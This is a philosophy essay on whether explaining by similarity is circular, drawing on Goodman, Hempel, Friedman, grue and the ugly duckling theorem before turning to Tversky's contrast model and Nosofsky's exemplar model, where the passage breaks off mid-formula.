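# Can explanation by similarity avoid circularity? The search for independent criteria of similarity

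## Explaining by likeness, and when an explanation is circular

Two things are similar if they are alike, either overall or in some respect, meaning a property or dimension such as colour or function. Similarity comes in degrees, so a plum is more similar to a cherry than to a brick. People use similarity to explain something by comparing it to something the listener already knows. A physics teacher compares an electric current to water in a pipe, a lawyer compares a new dispute to an old one, and some software explains a trained model's output by showing training cases similar to the input. Philosophers have doubted whether such comparisons explain anything by themselves. Any two things are alike in a great many respects, so a claim of similarity has little content until somebody picks the respects that count. The philosopher Nelson Goodman concluded that similarity is either empty or presupposes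 what it explains. The second of these objections is a charge of circularity, a term that covers several faults that differ greatly in seriousness.

### The penguin and the robin

A child asks her father why a penguin is a bird. He says it is like a robin. She asks in what way, and he says that both are birds.

In philosophy, the explanandum is what an explanation sets out to explain. Here it is the fact that the penguin belongs to the category of birds (a category is a class of things that people treat as being of one sort). The father has repeated that fact and mentioned a robin.

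His first answer made sense on one reading of the child's question, though, because the question has two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* points out that English speakers talk of explaining the meaning of a word, or how to bake a pie, whereas philosophical theories of explanation mostly concern why things happen. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965), the philosopher Carl Hempel saw a difference of logical form between such tasks, since a noun phrase is enough to pick out a symbol whose meaning needs explaining, but stating a fact takes a whole sentence. Pointing at a robin is sensible if the child wants to know what the word "bird" covers, since people learn words from samples. But if she wants to know what makes a penguin a bird, a second bird doesn't help until someone tells her what the two have in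 common.

### Three circles

An explanation is circular when it relies on the explanandum, or on something that we can define, explain or know only through the explanandum. Circularity in definition is different from circularity in explanation or in knowledge.

In the definitional circle, someone defines the similarity through the category, as the father does when he says "in being a bird". If we replace the similarity with this definition, his explanation becomes "a penguin is a bird because a penguin and a robin are both birds". The claim to be explained, that a penguin is a bird, now appears on both sides of "because". The circle is harder to spot when the definition refers to the category in other words, as it would if he had said that the two animals share an avian build.

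Suppose he does better and mentions feathers, a beak and the bones of the wing. The child can check these herself, and none of them means "bird". The explanation may still be circular. A biologist will say that penguins have feathers because they descend from feathered ancestors, which they share with robins. Many biologists would add that this descent is what makes an animal a bird. On that view, penguins resemble robins because both are birds, so the resemblance cannot explain why penguins are birds. Michael Friedman makes a related point about prediction in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974). A doctor who sees the spots that precede measles can predict the disease, but the spots don't help her understand why the patient has it. Feathers would likewise indicate that an animal is a bird without explaining why it is one.

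Whether the father's explanation is circular in this way depends on what makes something a bird. If a certain cluster of bodily features does, then he has explained why the penguin is a bird by pointing to those features. If ancestry does, he has only listed signs that it is one. The logic of similarity doesn't settle which view is right.

The evidential circle concerns grounds for belief. If the father says a penguin breathes like a robin, with air passing through its lungs in one direction, the child may ask how he knows. He has never seen inside a penguin, and inferred the similarity from the fact that penguins are birds. Because that fact is his only evidence for the similarity, he cannot offer the similarity as a reason to believe that penguins are birds.

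This circle is the mildest of them. *Concepts of Explanation*, a set of teaching notes, uses the example of the red shift, the stretching of light from distant galaxies. Astronomers explain the red shift by saying that the galaxies are receding, and the notes treat the red shift itself as the only reason to believe that they are. The explanation may still be good, but it cannot convince anyone who doubts that the light is shifted. Likewise, if a child already accepts that penguins are birds, the father's remark about lungs might teach the child something true about what birds have in common. But if palaeontologists disagreed about whether a fossil was a bird, the same circle would defeat the explanation, because it would assume the very point in dispute.

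Friedman's article also offers a more exact way to state the evidential fault, which he devised for counting laws of nature. Any statement S with a consequence P is logically equivalent to the pair "P" and "if P, then S", so one could pretend to have split a single piece of knowledge into two. Friedman therefore requires each part to be acceptable independently of S, which means roughly that there must be sufficient grounds for accepting it that are not also sufficient grounds for accepting S. The pair may fail this test, because our only ground for "if P, then S" might be S itself. In the father's case, S is "the penguin is a bird" and P is "the penguin is similar to a robin". He needs P and also the rule that whatever is similar to a robin is a bird. If he believes the rule for penguins only because he already counts penguins as birds, he has no independent support for it, however well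 he can defend P. Friedman admitted that he had nothing very illuminating to say about what independent acceptability is, so the test relies on a prior sense of what counts as a separate ground.

A definitional circle also creates the other two. If being similar to a robin just means being a fellow bird, then the penguin's being a bird is what makes it similar, and nobody can know that it is similar without knowing that it is a bird. The reverse does not hold. A child can see a penguin's feathers before she knows it is a bird, even if its ancestry explains both facts, and the father could learn about its lungs from a dissection. The three circles therefore need different repairs. The definitional circle needs a better-worded definition, the evidential circle needs the missing observation, and only a theory of what depends on what can deal with the explanatory circle.

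### Weak and strong independence

All these repairs require an independent criterion, a way of determining how similar two things are without using the category being explained. The literature on similarity uses two standards of independence, and arguments often shift from one to the other.

A criterion is weakly independent if it avoids the particular category at issue. "Has feathers" is weakly independent of "bird", provided that one can identify feathers without first identifying birds. A dictionary may define a feather as one of the growths that cover a bird's body, which would make the criterion circular. But people can also recognise a feather by its structure, a central shaft with fine branches, and palaeontologists have identified feathers on dinosaurs that they do not class as birds. Weak independence therefore depends on the whole chain of terms behind a criterion, not just on the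 criterion's own wording.

A criterion is strongly independent if it relies on no prior classification. "Has feathers" fails this standard because feathers are themselves a kind of thing, which the child must already be able to tell apart from fur, scales and fern leaves. Whether any criterion meets this standard is open to dispute, because even measuring length requires first deciding which edges to measure between.

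How much independence an explanation needs depends on how much it is meant to explain. The father wants to explain one category to one child, so weak independence is enough. She knows about feathers but not why penguins are birds, so he can use feathers to explain why they are, even if nobody has explained feathers to her. Friedman reports the standard answer to an old argument that science explains nothing because its basic phenomena remain unexplained, which is that a phenomenon can explain others without being explained itself. The same is true of the respects in which things are similar.

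A theorist who claims that all categories arise from similarity has more to explain. She may explain "bird" by feathers, "feather" by shafts and branches, and "shaft" by something else, with weak independence at every step. The series must then end in a classification that similarity has not explained, go on forever, or return to where it started. To stop it, she needs a strongly independent criterion. Showing that every comparison presupposes some classification is therefore a serious objection to her theory, but not to the father's answer about feathers. A defender who finds weakly independent respects in which birds are similar has still not explained how classification begins.

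### Reducing the unfamiliar to the familiar

The father's first answer sounds like an explanation because the child knows robins. An old and popular view of understanding supports that impression. On this view, to explain a thing is to reduce it to something familiar. The physicist Percy Bridgman held in 1927 that explanation means "reducing a situation to elements with which we are so familiar" that curiosity rests. William Dray, a philosopher of history, thought that optics explains the length of shadows because it lets us picture light as something that travels and either passes over a wall or is stopped by it. Lord Kelvin, the nineteenth-century physicist, went further and said he could not understand a phenomenon until he had a mechanical model of it.

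Hempel argued that reduction to the familiar is neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific explanation. It is not necessary because scientists often explain familiar things by unfamiliar ones, such as the dark night sky by the expansion of the universe. In 1826 the astronomer Heinrich Olbers reasoned that in a static universe with stars spread evenly through it, the whole sky should be intensely bright, and the incoming energy should correspond to a temperature above 10,000 degrees Fahrenheit. Hempel reports the explanation that the sky is dark because the universe is expanding, which greatly weakens the light that reaches us from very distant stars.

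Hempel argues that familiarity is not sufficient for explanation, citing a supposed explanation of telepathy in which separate minds rise from a common subconscious like islands from a submerged continent. The picture is easy to grasp, but it gives no reason to expect telepathy and does not indicate the conditions in which it should occur, so no test could count against it. In such cases, he writes, "familiarity breeds content, but no insight". He also objects that what is familiar to one person may be strange to another, whereas science looks for explanations that do not vary with the audience.

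Friedman's objection is simpler and, in the penguin example, more telling. He objects that being familiar with a thing is different from understanding it. Most people are familiar with refrigerators but have little idea why they behave as they do. Wilson and Keil generalise the point with "the shallows of explanation", their term for people's surprisingly limited ability to explain things in everyday life. The child who knows robins from the garden is in the same position, since she can recognise a robin but has never asked why it is a bird.

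Michael Scriven, a critic of Hempel's theory of explanation, tried to improve the view. According to Friedman, he explicitly rejected the appeal to familiarity but kept something close to it. In a 1962 essay, Scriven held that a complete explanation relates its object to the questioner's "realm of understanding", the things that he or she already understands. This is an improvement, and it shows what is wrong with the robin example. Unless the child understands why a robin is a bird, the comparison leaves her with the same question about the robin. But Scriven's condition is too strict as a general rule. Physicists explain many things by the behaviour of fundamental particles, which, as Friedman observes, is a brute fact that nobody understands in the relevant sense. Hempel objected instead that "realm of understanding" belongs to psychology and has no place in the logic of explanation.

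Friedman's own proposal requires no privileged starting point. He argued that science gives understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept. The laws of mechanics yield the behaviour of gases, planets and falling bodies, so one set of laws replaces several. Shaffer's *Unification and the Myth of Purely Reductive Understanding* disputes this account with a regress argument, and whether unification is the essence of explanation remains contested. Friedman's proposal still suggests how a good comparison with a robin might help a child understand another animal. If one fact about ancestry or anatomy accounts for both animals, she has fewer separate things to accept. That shared fact would explain the other animal even if she had never seen a robin.

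### Which respect the robin is meant to show

Suppose the child knows robins thoroughly and, as the familiarity view holds, this is enough to explain other things by them. She still cannot tell what her father means by "it is like a robin". A robin is small, flies, sings, hops about on lawns, eats worms, has feathers and lays eggs. A penguin also has feathers and lays eggs, but it doesn't fly or sing. Knowing more about robins makes his meaning harder to identify, since each further fact gives another respect in which he might be comparing the two. The respects that strike her first may also be the wrong ones. Like a robin, a bat is small and flies, so if "it is like a robin" were a sufficient reason for calling something a bird, we would have a fair case for calling a bat a bird.

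Hempel found the same gap in physics, where it can be measured. Water flows through a narrow pipe at a rate proportional to the difference in pressure between the ends, V = c(p₁ − p₂). An electric current is proportional to the difference in potential between the ends of the wire, I = k(v₁ − v₂). The factors c and k are both inversely proportional to length, but they differ in how they depend on thickness. The flow of water varies with the fourth power of the pipe's radius, and the current with the square of the wire's. Doubling the radius therefore gives sixteen times as much water but only four times as much current. A student who knows pipes well and hears only that a current is like water in a pipe cannot tell that the effect of length carries over and the effect of thickness does not. Hempel concluded that "is an analogical model of" is an incomplete expression, because the full statement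 has to name the two sets of laws with respect to which one system is a model of the other.

He also concluded that the analogy is dispensable, which is awkward for anyone who explains by examples. To match the laws of an old field with those of a new one, a scientist must first discover the new laws, and once she has them she can explain the new phenomena directly. By the same reasoning, the father must name feathers and anatomy before his comparison of the penguin with the robin has definite content, and once he has named them he no longer needs the robin.

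That verdict is too quick when applied to teaching. Hempel himself allowed that analogies can guide the search for new laws and make an explanation easier to follow. Strevens (2024) gives examples a larger role in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, holding that a person grasps a property to the extent that she can recognise its instances. A child who has handled a feather grasps the word "feathers" better than one who has only heard it. Seeing a robin can therefore teach a child something that a list of respects of similarity leaves out, but only once she knows which features to look at.

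Her father can tell her which feature to look at, and he will choose feathers rather than flight. Feathers are a weakly independent respect, so his definition of similarity doesn't refer to the category. But he relies on the category to choose feathers over flight, since he already knows that penguins are birds and bats are not.

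## Goodman's argument that similarity is either empty or presupposes what it explains

The father chose feathers over flight because he already knew which animals were birds. Goodman thought that philosophers who rely on similarity are often in the same position. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) he went through the jobs that philosophers had given it, such as explaining what makes two marks the same letter or why we expect the future to follow the past, and argued that it could do none of them. His reasoning comes to this:

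1. Any two things share some property, and no two things share all their properties. If "similar" means sharing at least one property, everything is similar to everything. If it means sharing all of them, nothing is similar to anything else.
2. Counting shared properties doesn't help, because any two things share exactly as many as any other two.
3. Counting only the important properties can give unequal totals, but somebody has to decide which ones are important, and the decision varies with context and interest.
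4. Naming the shared property makes the comparison definite, but then the word "similar" adds nothing to the statement that both things have that property.

Goodman concluded that similarity, as philosophers use it, tends either to vanish or to "require for its explanation just what it purports to explain". Someone must select the important properties before comparing things, but the explanation is circular only if they use the category being explained to make that selection. The list alone does not show that they do. Goodman argued for this case by case, and some of his cases support the charge much better than others.

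### Counting shared properties

Any two things share some property. A penguin and a brick, for example, both weigh less than a tonne. The more surprising claim is that a penguin shares as many properties with a brick as with a robin.

Goodman counted a thing's properties by counting the classes it belongs to. Suppose the universe contains only a penguin, a robin, a bat and a brick. Each can be in a class or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 classes. The penguin and the robin are both in four of these: the class of just those two, the same class with the bat added, the same class with the brick added, and the class of all four things. The penguin and the brick are also both in four, as swapping the robin and the brick in that list shows.

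The result holds for a universe of any size. A class that contains both members of a chosen pair can include or exclude each of the remaining n − 2 things, so 2^(n−2) of the 2^n − 1 classes contain both. The number of differences is also the same for every pair, since 2^(n−2) classes contain the penguin without the robin and just as many contain the robin without the penguin. Goodman added that in an infinite universe all these numbers are infinite and equal. Most discussions concentrate on the infinite case, but as Blumson points out in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, the argument works just as well for four things, so a better treatment of infinity won't solve the problem.

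### The ugly duckling theorem

One might object that nobody would mention belonging to the class of the penguin and the brick as a property. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe published a version of the argument that starts from ordinary descriptions. The robin satisfies both of the predicates "has feathers" and "flies", the penguin only the first, the bat only the second and the brick neither. For any selection of these four sorts of thing, we can use "and", "or" and "not" to build a predicate that is true of everything selected and nothing else among the four. That gives 16 predicates, if we count predicates that must apply to the same things as one. Any two of the four sorts of thing have four of these predicates in common.

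| Pair | Predicates that both satisfy |
|---|---|
| Penguin and robin | has feathers; has feathers or flies; has feathers or doesn't fly; flies or doesn't fly |
| Penguin and brick | doesn't fly; has feathers or doesn't fly; lacks feathers or doesn't fly; flies or doesn't fly |
| Penguin and bat | has feathers or flies but not both; has feathers or flies; lacks feathers or doesn't fly; flies or doesn't fly |

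Watanabe called the general result the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it seems to make an ugly duckling and a swan as similar as two swans. If a set of predicates includes every combination we can form from its members with "and", "or" and "not", then any two things that differ in at least one of these predicates share as many of them as any other two such things.

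This theorem is about predicates. Blumson explains that a conclusion about similarity requires two more assumptions. One is that every predicate corresponds to a property. The other is that the degree of similarity between two things depends only on how many properties they share and how many they don't. Together with the theorem, these assumptions imply that a raven is as similar to a writing desk as to a magpie. Blumson finds this barely believable, so he takes the argument as a reason to give up one of these two assumptions.

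If we count only simple predicates and ignore compounds, which things come out similar still depends on our vocabulary, and logic alone doesn't tell us which vocabulary to use. Suppose our simple predicates are "has feathers" and "flies". Then the penguin is like the robin in having feathers, like the brick in not flying, and like the bat in neither respect. Now suppose other people's simple predicates are "has feathers" and "matched", which applies to anything that either has feathers and flies or does neither. They can define "flies", since a thing flies if it has feathers and is matched, or lacks feathers and is unmatched, so they can make every distinction we can. Yet on their count the penguin is like the bat, because both are unmatched, and like the brick in neither respect.

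### Important properties

A more promising method is to weight the shared properties by importance. A feature weight is a number that represents how much a property counts in a judgement of similarity. The penguin is more similar to the robin than to the brick if we put all the weight on having feathers, but more similar to the brick if we put it all on being unable to fly.

Goodman objected that importance changes with every shift of context and interest. At an airport check-in, a spectator may notice the shape, size and colour of the bags, while the pilot is more concerned with their weight and the passenger with their destination and owner. Two black suitcases that are very similar to the spectator may therefore be very different to the pilot. His other example is three glasses. The first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water turned bright red by a drop of vegetable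 dye. The first two look more alike because both liquids are colourless, but a thirsty person will group the first with the third.

These examples show that a bare statement of similarity is incomplete, but not that it is hopeless, since many useful words behave the same way. Davies (2014), in *The Inscrutability of Colour Similarity*, compares "similar" with "big". A mouse can be big for a mouse without being a big animal, and nobody concludes that "big" is meaningless. Davies quotes David Lewis's view that the exact meaning of "similar" is "neither constant nor determinate". But Davies also describes a way to fix the meaning: we can stipulate that we mean whatever relation a particular speaker expresses by "more similar" at a particular time. Once we do this with the pilot, her claim that two bags are similar is either true or false.

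The pilot is not reasoning in a circle either. She attends to weight because a heavy load affects the aircraft, and she can see that without first sorting the bags into categories. The thirsty person's reason for caring about what is in the glass is just as independent of categories. The father has no such independent reason, since he picks feathers in order to show that the penguin is a bird. So although similarity depends on interests, this makes an explanation circular only when the interest is in the category itself.

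### Naming the respect

Goodman compared similarity with motion. It makes no sense to say that something moves unless we have a frame of reference in mind, and supplying one completes the statement. He argued that we must likewise say in what respect things are similar, but that once we do, we no longer need the word "similar". If the father says that the penguin and the robin are similar in having feathers, he has said that both have feathers. Goodman added that no single phrase can replace "similar" everywhere, so we have to find the right replacement each time, as if filling in a blank.

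That may count against the word "similar", but it doesn't undermine the father's explanation. If feathers make something a bird, he can explain why the penguin is one without using the word. The problem is more serious when the only thing anyone can find to put in the blank is the category itself.

Goodman's best example is the letter a. Marks that count as the same letter are not always more alike than marks that count as different letters. A small "a" looks more like a "d" than like a capital "A", and an "m" looks more like a "w" than like some capital Ms. Some writers had proposed that marks of the same letter are alike in one particular respect, their topology, which ignores size and bending and covers such things as how many holes a shape has. But if a writer leaves one loop of a capital "B" open, the letter has one hole, like an "O", and readers still take it for a B. Goodman suspected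 that the best we can say is that all a's are alike in being a's. That definition is circular, because it amounts to saying that all a's are a's.

Goodman offered this as a suspicion and supported it with failed attempts rather than a proof. Someone could define the letter a with a long list of the shapes that count as one, and the list would not contain the word "a". But to compile it, she would have to go through marks she already accepted as a's, so her choice of what to include would still depend on the category.

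In other cases, Goodman found that we group events by something other than their similarity. Two performances are of the same symphony if both comply with the score, however different they sound. Whether a scientist has repeated an experiment depends on the theory under test, so she cannot first repeat the experiment and then look for a theory. In ordinary life, what counts as repeating an action depends on our purposes. Someone who has just swatted a fly and is told "Do that again" may have to ask whether to swat another fly or to repeat the same movements. These criteria are not circular, but they come from the score, the theory or the purpose rather than from how alike the events are.

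Goodman thought that in other cases philosophers have the order of explanation backwards. People say that some sounds are soft because they are like soft materials. But any sound is like a soft material in some way, and he suggested that calling both "soft" may create the likeness that is supposed to explain it. He made a similar point about pictures. Likeness doesn't make something a picture, since a girl isn't a picture of her twin sister, and we can rank pictures of unicorns by realism although there are no unicorns for them to resemble. Even when a picture shows something real, he argued, we may judge the resemblance to be greater because we are used to the style and so find it realistic. If so, explaining the realism by the resemblance is circular. Goodman claimed only that this order of explanation is at least as likely as the usual one, and settling the matter would take evidence about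 how people judge pictures, which he did not give.

### Grue, and why the future will be like the past

Many philosophers have held that we assume the future will be like the past when we make predictions, and have worried about how to justify this assumption. Goodman said that the future will be like the past in some way no matter what happens.

He illustrated this with points on a graph. Suppose we measure y at x = 1, 2 and 3, and get 1, 2 and 3. A straight line through the points predicts 4 at x = 4. But the curve y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also passes through all three points, whatever c is, because the added term is zero at each of them. At x = 4 it gives 4 + 6c, which is 10 if c is 1 and 100 if c is 16. We can get any value we like by choosing c, and each will be like the earlier values in lying on the same curve. So nobody can predict anything from "the future will be like the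 past" until they say which curve they mean.

It is tempting to reply that the straight line is a natural choice and the other curves are contrived. Goodman had already shown, with an invented word, how hard it is to say what makes something contrived. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) defines it, a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald that gemmologists have examined so far is green. Every one of them is therefore also grue. Their records fit "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green", yet the two hypotheses disagree about the next emerald that somebody first examines after t, which is grue only if it is blue. (No emerald has to change colour for the grue hypothesis to be true. It merely implies that the ones we haven't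 examined by then are blue.)

Philosophers call a predicate projectible if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. "Green" seems to be projectible and "grue" does not, and the puzzle is to explain why. Rudolf Carnap proposed that the definition of a projectible predicate must not mention particular times or places. But suppose "bleen" applies to blue things examined before t and to green things not examined before t. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen". In her language, "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two languages are symmetrical in all their semantic and syntactic properties. Carnap's test therefore gives opposite results depending on which language we start from.

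The people with the word "matched" raised the same difficulty about counting. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe 1986) treats grue and the ugly duckling as two cases of a single theorem. In both cases we can redescribe the facts in a vocabulary that makes different things alike. Emeralds that are green before t and emeralds that are blue afterwards are all alike in being grue. Anyone who explains our predictions by saying that we expect new emeralds to be similar to old ones has to rule out being grue as a relevant similarity. If their only reason is that we don't make predictions with it, they have used our predictive practice to explain itself.

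Goodman suspected that our practice of induction gives us our standards of similarity, and not the reverse. He preferred "green" to "grue" because people have used "green" in far more predictions, a feature he called entrenchment. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, traced the puzzle to the dubious scientific standing of any general notion of similarity. He found this dubious standing remarkable because he thought that nothing is more basic to thought and language than our sense of similarity.

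### Natural properties

The counting argument depends on there being a great many properties, and the most popular way to resist it is to allow fewer. Critics have pointed out that, in his version, Goodman assumes both that a property is just the class of things that have it and that every class of things determines a property.

The assumption that properties are just classes is doubtful. If every animal with a heart also has kidneys, then having a heart and having kidneys pick out the same class, but they are surely different properties. Goodman replied that it is notoriously hard to tell whether properties of this finer kind are the same or different, and that nobody could seriously measure similarity by counting them. Rejecting the assumption also does little to solve the problem. Blumson's version of Watanabe's theorem merges two predicates only if nothing could satisfy one without the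 other. Having a heart and having kidneys therefore remain distinct, and every pair of things still comes out equally similar.

The argument depends more heavily on the assumption that every class gives us a property. If we drop it, pairs can share different numbers of properties, so some pairs can be similar and others not. Lewis dropped it, at least for this purpose. He distinguished abundant properties, one for every class however contrived, from sparse or natural properties, which make things similar when they share them. *Two Conceptions of Similarity* (Blumson 2018) illustrates the difference with the raven and the writing desk. Both belong to the class of ravens and writing desks, but that doesn't make them at all alike.

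On one view, context determines which properties are natural. The critics who identified Goodman's two assumptions accept that importance varies with context, but they deny that this is a reason to reject a measure based on important properties. Each context may determine which properties matter, and so fix a definite relation of similarity for that context. This is a good defence of the pilot, and it answers the charge that similarity is empty. It doesn't answer the charge of circularity, because it doesn't explain how a context determines which properties matter. In the father's context, they are determined by his knowledge of which animals are birds.

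Lewis proposed that the distinction between natural properties and the rest is a feature of the world itself. If he is right, similarity based on natural properties does not depend on our prior classifications, which would make it a strongly independent criterion. Using it as one raises several difficulties.

A shorter list of properties doesn't guarantee sensible results. The philosopher David Armstrong allowed a property for "red and square" but none for "not red" or "red or square". Blumson argues, following John Bacon, that on Armstrong's view each thing has at most one property, so no two different things resemble each other. Blumson's own solution keeps the abundant properties and weights them by how natural or important they are. This restores unequal degrees of similarity, but the weights then account for all the differences in degree, which the number of shared properties was supposed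 to explain.

Naturalness is also hard to define without mentioning similarity. If the natural properties are just those that make things similar when shared, we have explained each notion by the other. Blumson, in *Naturalness and Convex Class Nominalism*, examines a precise version of this pairing. We place things in a space, with less similar things farther apart, and call a property natural if the things that have it fill a region with no gaps or dents. Then we define how dissimilar two things are by the number of natural properties they don't share. Blumson argues that on these definitions every property is natural. Restricting the count to natural properties then excludes nothing, and Goodman's count applies again. Lewis gave natural properties other roles, such as being the ones relevant to causes, which might give us another way to identify them. But Blumson is sympathetic to the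 suspicion that no single set of properties can play all these roles.

Lewis did not want similarity to be completely fixed. His theory of what might have happened to a thing relies on comparing it with similar things in other possible worlds, and he let the relevant similarity vary with context. Guigon argues in *Overall similarity, natural properties, and paraphrases* that Lewis's degrees of naturalness and his belief that all possible worlds exist are together inconsistent with this variation. He also argues that both of the repairs he considers have drawbacks.

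Even if all these problems have solutions, the father would still have to find out that having feathers is highly natural and that flying is less so. If he can do this only by noticing that feathers go with being a bird, he has escaped the explanatory circle but not the evidential one. Lewis's theory may explain what makes a respect count, but it doesn't by itself explain how to recognise a respect that does.

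Colour may be a case where we can judge similarity without first relying on a category. The philosopher Alex Byrne separates genuine respects of similarity from "gruesome" ones of the kind that Goodman invented. There is a genuine respect in which blue is closer to purple than to yellow, although with enough ingenuity we can find countless gruesome respects in which it is closer to yellow. Most people will agree that purple is the closer match, and they don't seem to reach this judgement by first putting blue and purple into one category.

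It is harder to say what people agree about here. Some philosophers identify each colour with a way of reflecting light of different wavelengths. Davies discusses the objection that the reflectances of blue, purple and green things don't seem to stand in the same order of similarity as the colours. Byrne was confident that no plausible physical candidates for the colours stand in that order. Davies replies that the reflectances may do so even though nobody could discover it from a physical description. If either is right, we recognise this genuine respect by seeing the colours, and would not have found it from a list of their physical properties. That helps with colours, but nobody can see in this way that feathers matter more than flight to being a bird.

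### Degrees of likeness within a respect

Goodman claims that "similar" becomes superfluous once we name the respect in which things are similar. This works well for feathers, which a thing either has or lacks, but less well for weight, which varies by degree. A 20-kilogram suitcase and a 21-kilogram suitcase are similar in weight, but they don't have the same weight. If we replace "similar in weight" with "both have a weight", we say far too little, since every suitcase has a weight.

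Bags of 20 and 21 kilograms share the property of weighing between 19 and 22 kilograms. We could count how many such ranges two bags share, using only ranges of equal width. If each range starts at a whole number of kilograms and spans ten, bags of 20 and 21 kilograms share ten ranges, while bags of 20 and 25 kilograms share only six. But this works only because we count only unbroken ranges of one width. If we also allowed "weighs exactly 20, 21 or 58 kilograms" and every other collection of weights, Goodman's count would make all unequal weights equally similar. To pick out the unbroken ranges of one width, we must already know the order of the weights and how far apart they are. So although we no longer need the word "similar", as Goodman said, we still rely on the relation of being nearer or farther apart.

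Blumson argues that understanding similarity as nearness is logically independent of understanding it as sharing properties. In one of his examples, a pea is green, round and "yucky", while a chickpea is brown, round and has no taste. If we measure how unlike one thing is to another by counting the properties that the first has and the second lacks, the pea differs from the chickpea by two, but the chickpea differs from the pea by only one. The distance between two things, however, is the same in both directions. So Goodman's argument against counting shared properties doesn't automatically refute someone who treats similarity as distance.

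Goodman anticipated this reply. He asked whether he had overlooked the most significant kind of similarity, which holds between qualities such as hues or pitches and depends on how near they are in an ordering. He answered that even here we have a choice. We might call two musical pitches more alike the less they differ in vibrations per second. But middle C may sound more like high C than like one of its neighbours, although high C vibrates at least twice as fast. "Similar in pitch" can therefore refer to two orderings, and a speaker has to say which one she means. Once she has, the comparison has definite content, and she can make it without using a category, for instance by counting vibrations without knowing the names of any notes.

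Goodman also conceded a good deal to psychophysicists, who study how sensations vary with physical stimuli and map colours or sounds from people's judgements of which samples match or are closest. He allowed that if many methods give nearly the same map, nearness on it has a good claim to be the standard measure of similarity for those qualities, under the conditions of the experiments. He denied that we could check the map against everyday judgements, because we have no satisfactory way to hold everyday conditions steady. He thought that the experimenters create a measure more than they discover one, and that the measure then influences how people judge. As he noted, much the same is true of other systems of measurement, so this is hardly a reason to distrust the maps. An experimenter can also draw a map without using the category she later wants to explain with it, which is all that weak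 independence requires.

Goodman also thought similarity clear enough in ordinary conversation, when context and circumstances confine it, and he ended by calling statements of similarity "still serviceable in the streets". But he did not accept that good measures of single qualities add up to a measure of how similar two whole things are. With a map of colours and a scale of weights, we can measure how close two suitcases are in colour and in weight. To say how similar they are overall, we must also decide how much a difference in colour counts relative to a difference in weight, which we cannot learn from the map or the scale.

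## How categories shape judgements of similarity

A psychologist can estimate how much a difference in colour matters relative to a difference in weight by asking people to rate pairs of suitcases for similarity. She then works out how much each feature must matter to best reproduce the ratings. She doesn't need to know how people sort luggage into categories, but their own knowledge of those categories may affect their ratings. If two suitcases seem alike to a traveller partly because she counts both as hand luggage, their similarity can't fully explain why she counts them as hand luggage.

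Many psychologists have assumed that similarity comes before categorization. Hampton (2000) remarks in *The Role of Similarity in Natural Categorization* that the idea that we put things into categories because we find them similar seems uncontroversial, "if not circular". Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin challenged this assumption in 1985, arguing that how much a feature counts depends on the task and the other things on view, so two things have no single degree of similarity. They thought that psychologists needed to explain how people select the features. They concluded that similarity is "at least as much a consequence as a cause of conceptual coherence" (quoted in Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993, *Respects for Similarity*), where coherence is whatever makes the members of a category seem to belong together.

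Unlike most of Goodman's objections, the claim that categories shape judgements of similarity is about causes, and experiments can test it. If people find a category's members more alike after learning the category, then some of the likeness results from the category, but not necessarily all of it. A likeness that people noticed before they learned the category could still help explain how they learned it.

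### Tversky's contrast model

Murphy and Medin drew on the work of the psychologist Amos Tversky, who in 1977 proposed to measure the similarity of a to b by the formula

s(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

Here A is the set of a's features and B the set of b's. A ∩ B contains the features they share, A − B those only a has, and B − A those only b has. The function f measures how much the features in each set stand out, and θ, α and β are weights. Shared features raise the similarity and the others lower it.

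Because α and β can differ, a can be more similar to b than b is to a. Tversky found that people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. Suppose each feature counts as 1, the two countries share four features, and we know six further features of China but only two of North Korea. Let θ be 1, α 0.5 and β 0.25, so that the further features of the country mentioned first are weighted more heavily. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 4 − (0.5 × 2) − (0.25 × 6) = 1.5, and that of China to North Korea is 4 − (0.5 × 6) − (0.25 × 2) = 0.5.

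Tversky could avoid Goodman's counting problem only by starting with a short list of features and a value of f for each. He acknowledged that such a list is the product of "a prior process of extraction and compilation", in which people pick out what is relevant to their task. He also thought grouping things affects f. According to his diagnosticity hypothesis, a feature that helps divide the things on view into groups becomes more noticeable, and so counts for more in judgements of their similarity.

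He tested this with the names of countries. Some participants sorted four countries into groups, and others chose which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49 per cent chose Sweden and 36 per cent chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14 per cent chose Sweden and 60 per cent chose Hungary. The participants who sorted the countries tended to pair Austria with Sweden when the set included Poland, and with Hungary when it included Norway. Medin and colleagues explain that Poland drew attention to which countries were communist, as Poland and Hungary then were, while Norway drew attention to geography.

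The effect may be smaller than it looks. Norway is so like Sweden that some people would choose it instead of Sweden even if nobody changed their mind about which respects matter. Sweden and Norway together must have received 40 per cent in the second set, 9 percentage points less than Sweden's 49 per cent in the first, whereas Sweden's own share fell by 35 points. It is also unclear that the grouping came first. People who sort four countries into two pairs presumably put together the ones that seem most alike, so the sorting may be another measure of similarity and not its cause. Tversky did show that the answer to "which is most similar to Austria?" depends on the alternatives, but to show that categories change similarity, an experimenter has to give people a new category and test whether their similarity judgements change.

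### The generalized context model

Tversky's formula gives a degree of similarity, but no rule for getting from there to a category. Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, which he developed in the 1980s, includes such a rule. He proposed that people remember particular members of each category, called exemplars, and classify a new thing by its similarity to them. The model represents things as points in a similarity space, the sort of map that some philosophers have made into a theory of concepts. In a simple version with two dimensions, the distance between things i and j is

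d = w₁|i₁ − j₁| + w₂|i₂ − j₂|

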